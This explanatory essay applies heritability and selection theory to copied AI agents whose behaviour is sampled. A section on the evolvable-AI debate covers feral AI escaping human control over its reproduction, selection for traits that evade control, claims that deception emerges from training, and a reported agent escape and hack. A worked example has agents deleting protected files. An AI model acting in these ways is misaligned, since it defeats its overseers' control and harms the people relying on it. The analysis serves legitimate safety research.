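# Heritability of AI dispositions: how far copied agents behave like their parents when behaviour is sampled

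## Heritability and what passes from one agent to its copy

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through a surrounding program, which supplies instructions, runs tools such as a file editor or a web search, and feeds the results back to the model. Two agents with the same model, instructions and task can still behave differently. For example, one may find and repair a software fault while the other edits the wrong file and stops. An agent is easy to copy because its instructions are text, which a computer copies without error, but how much of its behaviour will reappear in the copy is a statistical question. In quantitative genetics, the branch of biology concerned with measurable traits such as height or milk yield, the corresponding quantity is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that offspring tend to repeat.

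Runs of the same agent can differ widely. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, surrounding program and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Most of the variation does not show in these totals, because a chance success on one task offsets a chance failure on another. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on more than a third of the tasks. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small differences grew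 into different approaches to the problem.

### What a model samples, and what one can copy

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The software adds that token to the text, and the probabilities at the next step depend on it, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the run.

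Temperature is the setting that controls how much the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has score s_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks others. If two candidate tokens have scores one unit apart, it picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2.

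In practice, an agent's runs can differ even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to the servers. A server processes many users' requests together in batches whose size varies with the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a slight difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. In runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, the share of tasks that one agent solved at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

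Randomness also comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists tools that fail, services that respond slowly or refuse further requests, time limits, and scoring rules that accept an answer in one wording and reject it in another. Execution noise is a convenient name for the differences in behaviour between runs of the same agent, whether they come from sampling or from circumstances.

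An agent's configuration is everything that defines it apart from the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It includes the system prompt (the standing instructions), any stored memory, the tools and settings such as temperature. All of this is data that can pass to a copy intact. Temperature can change an agent's average behaviour as well as how much it varies. For example, on the simpler of the two surrounding programs that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. A copy does not inherit the random draws behind its parent's behaviour, because its own outputs are sampled separately.

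Because an agent's behaviour is sampled, a single run describes the agent poorly. A disposition is a tendency, which can be expressed as a probability or an average over many runs. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) measures dispositions in a population of system prompts that all run on one unchanging model. It describes each prompt by how often the resulting agent claims each issue in a negotiation game, or accepts an offer, across a fixed set of scripted situations.

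### What selection requires

Biologists distinguish the material an organism inherits (its genotype) from the traits it shows (its phenotype). An agent's configuration corresponds to the genotype, and its behaviour to the phenotype. Selection acts on behaviour, but copying passes on the configuration. For example, a developer might run twenty agents, pick the five with the best results, and copy their configurations to make new agents.

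The usual conditions for natural selection come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who gave versions of them in 1970 and 1980. In the 1980 version, individuals must vary in some trait; the variation must be at least partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals; and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. The 1970 version required fitness, meaning success in leaving offspring, to be heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) points out that this requirement is too strong. If tall individuals have more offspring this generation and height is heritable, average height will rise, even if height has no effect on how many offspring individuals have in the next generation.

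Lewontin requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than two individuals picked at random, although some theorists have held that selection depends on faithful copies. It also does not matter whether nature or a person does the selecting, so the developer with twenty agents meets the conditions if the agents' behaviour is heritable at all.

### Heritability as the slope of a line

To estimate heritability, measure a trait in a number of parents and in their offspring, and plot each pair as a point, with the parent's value on the horizontal axis and the offspring's on the vertical. Then fit the straight line that best predicts offspring from parents, the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Its slope is the heritability. A slope of 1 means that a parent one unit above another has offspring one unit higher on average, and a slope of 0 means that knowing the parent does not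 help. In symbols, with Z for the parent's trait and Z′ for the offspring's,

slope = Cov(Z, Z′) / Var(Z),

where the covariance measures how far the two values rise and fall together. As *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* notes, this definition makes no assumption about genes or any other mechanism, which is why it carries over to agents without strain.

Geneticists also use another definition, which divides the variation in a trait by its causes. For agents that run on one model, two causes are enough to begin with. Let G be the amount by which a configuration's average behaviour lies above or below the population's average, and let E be the amount that execution noise adds in one particular run. Write V_G for the variance of G across the configurations in the population and V_E for the variance of E between runs of one configuration. With m for the population average, a parent's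 measured trait and that of its exact copy are

Z = m + G + E and Z′ = m + G + E′.

Zamani-Dahaj, Burnetti and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, write the traits of parent and offspring yeast cells in just this way, with the same genetic value in both and fresh noise in each. Since E and E′ are independent of each other and of G, the only thing that makes Z and Z′ vary together is G, and their covariance is V_G. The variance of the parents' trait is V_G + V_E. Hence

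slope = V_G / (V_G + V_E).

Suppose V_G is 1 and V_E is 3. The slope is then 0.25, so if a parent scored 8 points above the mean, its copies will score 2 points above the mean on average. The copies score lower even though the copying was accurate, because an average of 6 of the 8 points for parents with that score came from chance in the sampled run, which copies don't inherit.

Repeatability is the variance between configurations divided by that variance plus the variance between repeated runs of one configuration. It can be computed without any offspring, and for exact copies it equals the heritability. Mustahsan and colleagues compute the same ratio for tasks instead of configurations. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, they obtained 0.304 for an agent using GPT-4o, so about 70% of the variation came from differences between runs of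 the same task. This gives an idea of how large execution noise can be, but it is not a heritability, because it compares easy questions with hard ones rather than one agent with another.

Heritability also depends on how many runs go into one measurement. Averaging over n independent runs reduces the variance of the noise to V_E / n. With the numbers above, judging each parent by a single run gives a slope of 0.25, and judging each by its average over nine runs gives 0.75. Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues found a similar effect in yeast that grows in clusters. The size at which a cluster reproduces depends on the shape of its cells. In nearly all the populations they simulated from their measurements, cluster size was more heritable than cell shape, even though the mutations acted only on shape, because random differences among a cluster's many cells largely cancel out. An agent's disposition,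 defined as its average over infinitely many runs, would have a heritability of 1 under exact copying, but selection always relies on a finite number of runs.

The derivation rests on assumptions that can fail. One is that whatever the parent passes on is independent of the parent's own luck. *Immuno-epidemiological Modeling of HIV-1 Predicts High Heritability of the Set-Point Virus Load* found a case in its model of HIV infection where this assumption failed, and the slope was higher than the true inherited share. An agent that records the events of its run in a memory and passes that memory on breaks the assumption in the same way. The slope is also too high if parents and offspring share easy tasks that other families of agents do not get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* stresses that genes and environments can also interact. For example, a cautious prompt may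 help on one kind of task and hinder on another, in which case no single V_G describes the prompt across both.

### One parent, two parents, and the correlation

Broad-sense heritability counts all genetic variance, including effects that arise only when certain genes occur together. Narrow-sense heritability counts only the additive part, which is the sum of the genes' separate effects. Animals with two parents need the narrow sense, because each parent passes on half of its genes and the mixing breaks up many combinations. Groen Kennisnet's breeding textbook page *5.9 Simply estimating the heritability* explains that, for the same reason, the slope on a single parent shows only half the heritability in such animals, and breeders plot offspring against the average of both parents. A copied agent has one parent and receives its whole configuration. If an instruction works only when a certain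 tool is present, the copy gets both. V_G here therefore includes the effects of combinations, the slope needs no doubling, and the heritability is broad-sense.

Viruses are a natural example of inheritance from one parent. Bonhoeffer, Fraser and Leventhal (2015), in *High Heritability Is Compatible with the Broad Distribution of Set Point*, study the level at which the amount of HIV in a patient's blood settles after the first months of infection. The virus passes from donor to recipient, but the recipient's genes and circumstances are new each time, so variation in them counts towards V_E. They cite a pooled heritability estimate of 33% from donor-recipient pairs (95% confidence interval 20% to 46%).

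The correlation between parents and offspring is often the same as the slope. The correlation divides the covariance by the product of the two generations' standard deviations, while the slope divides it by the variance of the parents alone, so the two are equal when both generations vary equally. They differ when one generation varies more or is measured more carefully than the other. For example, with V_G at 1, V_E at 3 and one run per parent, averaging ten runs for each offspring instead of using one raises the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.44, because the offspring's values are less noisy, but the slope stays at 0.25. Choosing only high-scoring parents narrows their range and lowers the correlation, but doesn't change the slope if the relation is linear. The slope is therefore the better number to use across experiments, and it is the one that predicts the effect of selection.

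### The breeder's equation

That prediction takes the form

R = h²S.

S is the selection differential, the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population they came from. R is the response to selection, the change that selection causes in the next generation's average. The symbol h² stands for heritability itself, not its square. For populations that reproduce asexually, biologists use the broad-sense value, H², instead. The equation follows from the fitted line, because raising the parents' average by S raises the predicted average of the offspring by the slope times S.

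Groen Kennisnet gives a slope of 0.64 for the height of Arabian horses at the withers. Suppose a herd averages 150 cm and the breeder mates only horses that average 155 cm. The parents' advantage over the herd, S, is 5 cm, so the foals' advantage, R, is 0.64 × 5 = 3.2 cm, and they will grow to an average of 153.2 cm. The other 1.8 cm of the parents' advantage came from causes that foals do not inherit, such as feeding.

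The equation covers only the change that selection causes. Offspring may also differ from their parents in a consistent direction even without selection, and this transmission bias adds to the response or reduces it. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* describes an example by the philosopher Robert Brandon in which heritability is about three quarters and individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, but the population does not change because some offspring fall below their parents by just enough to cancel the gain. The paper also describes a case without such an overall drop. Tall individuals have taller offspring on average, but the one tall individual with by far the most offspring has many short ones, so average height does not change. A slope that weights every parent equally misses this, and it would mislead in the same way for a population of agents in which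 one much-copied prompt passes on its behaviour badly.

### Why shared weights do not count

The model weights do more than anything else to determine how an agent behaves, but they add nothing to heritability in a population whose agents all share them, because heritability concerns variation. Groen Kennisnet's *5.10 Misconceptions about the heritability* explains that a heritability of 0.40 means that 40% of the variation in a trait is due to variation in genes, not that genes determine 40% of the trait. Likewise, weights that all agents share cannot account for differences between agents. If half of the agents moved to a different model, the choice of model would vary between agents and copies could inherit it, so it would enter V_G.

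Heritability is therefore a property of a trait in a particular population, not of an individual agent. For example, in a population made up entirely of agents like the two with identical instructions, V_G is zero, every difference in behaviour is execution noise, and the slope of offspring on parent is zero even though each copy is perfect. Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues prefer to call heritability undefined in a population of a single type. Under either definition, a developer who copies the best performer from such a population will get the same average performance as before.

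## Whether selection needs exact copying

The breeder's equation predicts a response to selection whenever heritability is above zero, even if offspring resemble their parents only roughly. The biologist Richard Dawkins's well-known account of evolution requires much closer copying. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he described natural selection as a contest between replicators, entities that pass on faithful copies of their structure. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, explains that genes fit this description better than organisms do because an organism lasts for one generation, whereas a stretch of DNA can persist for many as a series of nearly identical copies, with only occasional mutations.

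### Resemblance as a comparison

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that selection does not need replicators. It does need offspring to be more like their parents than like random members of the population, so no fixed standard of copying accuracy can define the resemblance required. If offspring typically differ from their parents by 2 cm in height, they resemble them closely in a population where two random individuals typically differ by 10 cm, but not in one where random individuals also typically differ by 2 cm. Godfrey-Smith adds that replicators seem to have one parent each, while selection also works in species where offspring have two.

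Accurate copying matters more over many generations than over one. With a slope of 0.25, parents 8 points above the mean have offspring 2 points above it. If the slope is low only because of execution noise, and configurations are copied intact, the 2 points remain after selection stops. Each further generation of equally strong selection adds another 2, as long as the configurations still vary enough. If each act of copying instead removes three quarters of the parent's distance from the original mean, the slope is still 0.25, but without further selection the 2-point gain shrinks to 0.5 in the next generation and 0.125 in the one after. Even if selection continues at the same strength, the total gain levels off below 3 points. Selection can therefore have an effect whenever the slope is above zero, but how far the effects accumulate depends on what the copies retain.

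### Heritable, favoured and unchanged

Philosophers call short lists of conditions for evolution, such as Lewontin's, "recipes", because any population that meets the conditions should evolve. Godfrey-Smith's counterexamples show that some populations meet every condition without evolving, and that others evolve even though they fail to meet one.

One of them involves timing. Every individual splits into two offspring of its own type, but type A takes one day and type B takes two. Lewontin's 1980 recipe requires different variants to leave different numbers of offspring, and here everyone leaves two. Yet after four days one A has become 16 and one B has become 4. The recipe fails here because it assumes that all generations begin and end together. Agents that finish their tasks and spawn copies at different speeds would cause the same problem.

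Robert Brandon's example of biased inheritance has twelve individuals who vary in some trait, such as wealth:

| Number of parents | Parent's trait | Offspring per parent | Trait of those offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33, if they had any |

The slope is 0.75, yet the new generation again contains four individuals at each value.

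In Godfrey-Smith's example of the tall parent with many short offspring, three individuals have height 1 and three have height 2. Five of the six have one offspring each, of their own height. The other, a tall one, has seven offspring, four tall and three short. Average height is 1.5 in both generations, although the slope of offspring height on parent height is 0.86. Counting each parent once per offspring when fitting the line lowers the slope to 0.67, which is closer to the inheritance that selection acts on but still well above zero.

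Selection can also favour the middle of the range. Suppose individuals of intermediate height have the most offspring, and equal numbers of those offspring are short and tall, while short and tall parents have offspring of their own height. The slope of offspring height on parent height is 1, and fitness differs between the three groups, but the short and tall offspring of intermediate parents can exactly replace the short and tall individuals that selection removes.

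### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, accounts for such cases exactly. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ).

Z is a parent's trait, and Z̄ is the population average of Z. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. ΔZ is the average trait of an individual's offspring minus the individual's own trait. E_w is an average that weights each parent by its number of offspring.

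The equation follows from simple algebra that doesn't assume accurate copying or genes. The average of the new generation is the average of w(Z + ΔZ) over the parents, which is the average of wZ plus the average of wΔZ. Because w averages 1, subtracting Z̄ from the average of wZ leaves the covariance of w and Z.

The covariance is the selection term, which equals the selection differential S from the breeder's equation when each parent is counted once per offspring. The other part, the transmission term, is the average difference between offspring and their own parents. In Brandon's example, the parents average 1.78 when counted once per offspring and the whole population averages 1.67, so the selection term is +0.11. The offspring average 1.67, so the transmission term is −0.11 and the two cancel. In the example of the tall parent with seven offspring, the terms are +0.25 and −0.25. When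 selection favours intermediate height, both terms are zero, because the equation tracks only the average and this kind of selection acts on the spread.

Heritability does not appear in this version. The philosopher Samir Okasha rearranged the equation to bring it in, and Bourrat (2014), in *How to Read ‘Heritability’ in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection*, sets out the steps. The result is

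ΔZ̄ = h²Cov(w, Z) + Cov(w, e) + E(ΔZ),

where h² is the slope, e is the amount by which a parent's offspring lie above or below the fitted line, and E(ΔZ) counts every parent equally. The breeder's equation consists of the first term alone. For Brandon's population, the three terms are 0.083, 0.028 and −0.111, so what cancels selection is a general tendency of offspring to fall below their parents. For the population with the tall parent, they are 0.214, −0.143 and −0.071. Here most of the loss comes from the middle term, because the parent with the most offspring is also the one whose offspring fall furthest below the line.

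The two versions describe exactly copied agents differently. If parents are 8 points above the mean and their copies are 2 points above it, Price's version has a selection term of +8 and a transmission term of −6, even though the copying was perfect. In Okasha's version, h² accounts for the drop, so the first term is +2 and the other two average zero. A negative transmission term is therefore not evidence of copying errors.

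Neither version specifies why some individuals had more offspring. Individuals with more of a trait may have had more offspring by chance, or because the trait happened to accompany another one that helped them. For example, if a developer keeps copying an agent because it has a good search tool, the agent's verbose prompt will spread too. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds a causal condition, defining evolution by natural selection as change due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. For those who still want a recipe, he offers one that also rules out directional bias in inheritance.

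### Survival as a form of inheritance

A model by Earnshaw-Whyte (2012) is a harder problem for recipes, because selection seems to work in it with no heritability. Individuals belong to type A or type B. In each period an A has a 70% chance of surviving and a B a 30% chance, and every survivor then has one offspring, which is equally likely to be A or B. The parent's type does not help to predict the offspring's, so the slope is zero. Yet when Bourrat simulated the model with 5,000 individuals, type A rose from half the population to a stable majority of more than 60%. Earnshaw-Whyte concluded that biologists should abandon the classical account of natural selection.

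Bourrat's answer is that the slope leaves out the surviving parents, who belong to the next period's population as much as their offspring do. He would measure the later trait that corresponds to each individual as

z′ = (s·z + n·z′_o) / (s + n),

where s is 1 if the individual survives and 0 if it dies, n is its number of offspring and z′_o is their average trait. The slope of z′ on z is what he calls temporal heritability. It is the sum of a part due to survival (persistence heritability) and a part due to offspring (generational heritability).

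If A is scored as 1 and B as 0, a surviving A and its offspring average 0.75, and a surviving B and its offspring average 0.25. The slope is therefore 0.5, and all of it comes from survival. This slope correctly predicts that half of the gain from selection remains after reproduction. If the population starts with equal numbers of A and B, selection raises the share of A from 50% to 70%, and reproduction brings it back to 60%.

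Bourrat also ran the reverse case, in which every offspring is an exact copy of its parent but each surviving parent has a 50% chance of switching type. The population followed the same course as before. Exact copying into offspring was not enough for A to take over, because half of the population were surviving parents, which did not reliably keep their type. An agent that stays in service while its memory changes would have a similar effect.

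The main reply is that survival is a poor substitute for reproduction. Godfrey-Smith treats a difference in death rates as only a fragment of natural selection until it affects reproduction. Bourrat himself grants that persistence alone does not readily produce the complex adaptations that reproduction makes possible. His redefinition accounts correctly for populations with overlapping generations, but it doesn't show that selection can produce much without offspring that resemble their parents.

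### Selection on its own

In a later paper, *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, Bourrat (2019) gives another defence of the replicator view by separating two questions. The first is whether selection contributes to a change while other processes are also at work. From this perspective, which he calls contextual, inexact inheritance is no obstacle. The second is what selection does on its own, without mutation, migration or drift (change through accidents of survival and reproduction). From this "pure" perspective, he argues, selection needs perfect inheritance.

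Bourrat begins with two parents of heights 2 and 4, who have two and four offspring respectively. No offspring is exactly as tall as its parent, but each is closer in height to its own parent than to the other, and average height rises from 3 to 3.38. These figures fit more than one explanation. The parents may have the same inherited makeup, and the taller one may have grown up where food was plentiful. If offspring settle near their parents, the slope of offspring height on parent height will then be positive even though there is no inherited difference for selection to act on. Alternatively, the parents may differ in an inherited property that affects height and pass it on unreliably. In that case selection is at work, but every inexact copy also creates a new inherited difference, which Bourrat classes as mutation. Selection can therefore occur without mutation only where copying is exact.

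He anticipates the objection that he has won the argument by definition. He replies that he first distinguished selection from drift by their causes, and only then asked where inexact copying belongs and found that it fits neither. Selection works through differences in properties that stay fixed over the relevant range of circumstances, such as having a particular gene, whereas drift works through differences that circumstances produce. For example, one of two animals equally susceptible to a disease may catch it by chance, use up its fat and have fewer offspring.

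The distinction is reasonable, but it only changes how we classify a process. Both views allow the same outcome in any real population. The requirement is also looser than it sounds, since Bourrat explains in a note that by "perfect" he means exact copying most of the time, and he accepts that whether two things count as identical depends on how finely we describe them. His example of the well-fed family is a stronger objection to the opposing view, because it shows that a positive slope does not establish inheritance.

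An agent's configuration is a fixed property in Bourrat's sense, and its luck in a particular run is like the animal's illness. An exactly copied prompt therefore meets his strict condition even if execution noise brings the slope for measured behaviour close to zero. A reworded prompt does not meet the condition, at least if prompts are described word for word, even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

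### The dispute over evolvable AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection and that selection tends to make its products selfish. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks holds that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because there are many of them, they differ in fitness, and later ones retain some features of earlier ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these conditions but consider them a bare minimum.

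To make finer distinctions, Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, including copying fidelity. The clearest cases of natural selection have high fidelity but still allow some mutation. In cells with a nucleus, for example, proofreading and repair keep mutations to at most about one in ten billion DNA letters per generation. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply without any source of variation. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks does not specify whether variation in AI systems would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. They also point out that developers borrow from each other's systems, so a system may inherit features from many sources, which mixes lines of descent and weakens natural selection.

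Boudry and Friederich put more weight on who controls reproduction, because selective breeding can produce very different results from natural selection. Breeders have made many dogs docile by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control, and they consider present AI systems domesticated. GPT-4, for instance, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with variations and competing with other models. Domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality, but Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect selfishness unless breeders want it or lose control. They agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems would be a grave danger.

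In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. But they are less confident that people will stay in control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their reasons. Imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help AI systems evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. AI systems could also inherit traits that their predecessors acquired and improve themselves by design, without waiting for random mutations. Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be central and complete.

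The comparison with antibiotics depends on heredity as well as on control. If an agent escapes deletion through luck in a single run, its copies will be no better at escaping, and the same measures will work as well as before. Resistance builds up only if descendants of the agents that escaped are more likely to escape than other agents are.

Müller and colleagues also question the comparison with farm animals. Breeders selected for traits such as fur colour and milk, which do not affect how easily people can control an animal, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may. They add that where model weights are public, anyone can copy and modify a system, so there is no single breeder. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, and that chess programs have become far stronger without becoming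 harder to control. He takes the same view of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, because scores on benchmarks chosen by people largely determine which agents have offspring. People therefore control reproduction in that system, but they may not control every trait that spreads, since Godfrey-Smith's point about traits that accompany useful ones applies to breeders too.

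PNAS published Boudry's commentary on the paper in July 2026 with a short reply from Müller and colleagues, and Boudry's essay *What Does AI Want?* discusses the exchange. Müller and colleagues maintain that deception already emerges from training. Boudry answers that this only looks like deception, because whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future propagation. He had argued earlier that a Darwinian explanation would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on, whereas developers retrain models to remove it. He maintains that AI systems have been domesticated throughout their history. A reader commenting on the essay objects that OpenAI's agents had by then broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Such an escape shows a loss of control over what agents do, but to be feral in Boudry's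 sense, they would also have to reproduce without human supervision. Selection could then shape them only if their copies differed in heritable ways.

The reply also warns that as AI systems grow more complex, people will no longer understand their inner workings and will have to judge them "phenotypically", by their behaviour. Boudry thinks this is probably true and carries some risk, but he points out that animal breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing genetics. Their success depended on how heritable their chosen traits were, and low heritability would slow the deliberate breeding of agents for safety as much as it would slow evolution in the wild.

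## A prompt copied exactly, with behaviour sampled anew

A breeder who judges agents by their behaviour has to infer their configurations from what they happened to do. An example with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple shows that one run reveals little about a configuration, but selection can still act quickly.

Suppose all agents in a population run on the same language model and do the same task, and an agent misbehaves if it deletes a file that its instructions protect. Half the agents have a system prompt under which they misbehave in 2% of runs, and the other half have one under which they misbehave in 10%. Each offspring gets an exact copy of its parent's prompt, so it has the same probability of misbehaving.

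### One run per agent

Score a run 1 if the agent misbehaves and 0 if it does not. The population average is 0.06, and each configuration lies 0.04 from it, so the variance between configurations is

V_G = 0.04² = 0.0016.

A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). The variance between runs is therefore 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 with one prompt and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 with the other, which gives an average of

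V_E = (0.0196 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.0548.

Together they make 0.0564, and heritability is 0.0016 / 0.0564 = 0.028, or about 0.03.

Counting agents gives the same answer. Of 1,000 agents, 500 with each prompt, about 60 misbehave in their single run: 50 with the 10% prompt and 10 with the 2% prompt. Copies of these 60 will misbehave in 8.67% of runs, because five in six carry the 10% prompt. Copies of the other 940 will misbehave in 5.83% of runs. Since parents score only 0 or 1, the slope of offspring on parent is the difference between those two averages, 0.0867 − 0.0583 = 0.0284.

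More than nine in ten copies of a misbehaving parent will therefore behave well on their first run, even though their prompts are identical to the parent's. Someone who compared only one run of the parent with one run of a copy could easily conclude that the copying had failed.

### A hundred runs per agent

Now score each parent and each offspring by its average over 100 runs. V_G stays at 0.0016, but the variance due to noise falls to 0.0548 / 100 = 0.000548. Heritability is then

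0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.000548) = 0.74.

A single run reveals little about which prompt an agent has, because 98% of agents with the better prompt and 90% of agents with the worse one leave the file alone. Over 100 runs, agents with the better prompt misbehave about 2 times (standard deviation 1.4) and agents with the worse prompt about 10 times (standard deviation 3), so their scores seldom overlap.

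Heritability reaches 0.5 when the number of runs equals V_E / V_G, which here is about 34. Reaching 0.9 takes nine times as many, about 308. These numbers are high because the behaviour is rare and the two prompts differ by only 8 percentage points. They assume that the runs are independent and cover the circumstances that matter. A hundred runs of one task give a good estimate of an agent's behaviour on that task, but not on others.

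### Selecting the agents that misbehaved

Suppose next that the developer goes back to one run per agent and copies only the agents that misbehaved. No one would do this on purpose, but it could happen by accident if deleting the file raised the score the developer uses to pick parents.

An agent with the 10% prompt is five times as likely to qualify as one with the 2% prompt. Each round of selection therefore multiplies the odds of the 10% type by five, from 1:1 to 5:1 and then 25:1.

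| | Share with the 10% prompt | Average misbehaviour | Heritability, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 50% | 6.0% | 0.028 |
| After one round | 83% | 8.7% | 0.011 |
| After two rounds | 96% | 9.7% | 0.003 |

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, gives the same result. All the chosen parents score 1 and the population averages 0.06, so S is 0.94. Multiplying by the heritability of 0.0284 gives R = 0.0267, which takes the average from 6% to 8.67%. In the second round, S is 0.913 and heritability is 0.0112, so R is 0.0103 and the average reaches 9.69%. Heritability falls because most agents now have the same prompt, which leaves less variation in the population.

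Low heritability did not make the change slow, because the response also depends on S. The standard deviation of the scores is √0.0564, or 0.237, so an advantage of 0.94 is almost four standard deviations. It also helps to compare the response with the differences between configurations, which are all that selection can use. Dividing both sides of the breeder's equation by the standard deviation of configurations, σ_G, gives

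R / σ_G = h × S / σ_P,

where σ_P is the standard deviation of the measured scores and h is the square root of heritability. Here h is 0.168, so the response is 0.168 × 3.96, or two thirds of σ_G, in one generation. Because of the square root, a hundredfold drop in heritability costs only a factor of ten in response if selection is equally strong in standard deviations.

With selection this strong, each of the 60 misbehaving agents in 1,000 must have about 17 offspring to keep the population at its original size. A cow could not have that many calves, but copying a prompt 17 times takes almost no effort.

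The percentages are expected values, and results in small populations can differ greatly from them. If exactly one agent in a population of 20 misbehaves, it becomes the parent of the entire next generation. There is a 16% chance that this agent has the 2% prompt, in which case selecting for misbehaviour leaves the population with only the better prompt.

### Selecting the agents that behaved well

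A developer would normally want to do the opposite and copy only the agents that left the file alone. Heritability is still 0.028, but progress is very slow. The chosen parents score 0, so S is only −0.06, R is −0.0017, and average misbehaviour falls from 6% to 5.8%. Since 90% of one type and 98% of the other pass the test, each round multiplies the odds that an agent is the 10% type by 0.918. It takes 19 rounds to bring that type down to 17% of the population, whereas copying only the agents that failed the test brought the other type down to 17% in one round.

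The developer can get the same result in a single generation by copying only agents with 19 clean runs. About 68% of agents with the 2% prompt and 14% of those with the 10% prompt would pass. When each agent runs only once, rare misbehaviour is hard to select against because a clean run is very weak evidence about the prompt. It is easy to select for, since even one lapse is strong evidence.

### Why execution noise is not mutation

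Execution noise sometimes leads the developer to pick the wrong parents. Ten of the 60 misbehaving agents have the 2% prompt and were selected because of an unlucky run. If the developer could observe dispositions directly and choose only agents with the 10% prompt, that prompt's share would reach 100% in one generation instead of 83%. The noise therefore weakens selection, but it doesn't alter any agent's configuration. The unlucky agents still pass on the 2% prompt, and their offspring misbehave in 2% of runs.

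A mutation changes what later generations inherit. Suppose each copy had a 10% chance of switching to the other prompt. After one round of selection, the 10% type would make up 77% of the population instead of 83%. The gain would fade once selection stopped. Even if selection continued, the 10% type would reach only about 88%, whereas it approaches 100% when behaviour is noisy but prompts are copied exactly.

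More runs per agent reduce the effect of noise but do not correct errors in copying the prompt. In the example with copying errors, repeatability over 100 runs is still 0.74, because each agent is as consistent with itself as before, but the slope of offspring on parent falls to 0.60. Comparing repeatability with the slope can therefore distinguish unreliable copying from unreliable behaviour, provided that nothing else makes offspring differ from their parents.

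Mutation, unlike noise, can also supply new variants. Without mutation, the population in the example can never misbehave in more than 10% of runs, however long selection lasts, because no prompt with a higher rate exists. The distinction between noise and mutation no longer holds for an agent that writes its experiences into an inherited memory.

### How much real agents vary from run to run

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of repeated runs across configurations. The researchers gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating how far the light of distant galaxies has shifted towards red. For each task, the sandbox contained a published specialist model that the agent had to find and operate. The researchers varied how much information the agent received, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt told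 it to check its answer, how much time it had, and which of three model sizes it ran on. Each of the resulting 432 configurations attempted every task five times.

On the three tasks where the specialist model outperformed the general one, 39.4% of the variance in scores lay between configurations and 60.6% between runs of the same configuration. A few runs with very poor scores can inflate the variance between runs, so Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the runs that clearly beat a trivial answer. Among those runs, 46.1% of the variance lay between configurations.

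These shares are repeatabilities, and they are far higher than the 0.03 in the constructed example. One reason is that a score on a sliding scale carries more information than a yes or no about a rare event. Another is that the configurations were designed to differ greatly, and some of the difference came from model size, which would not vary in a population of agents with the same weights.

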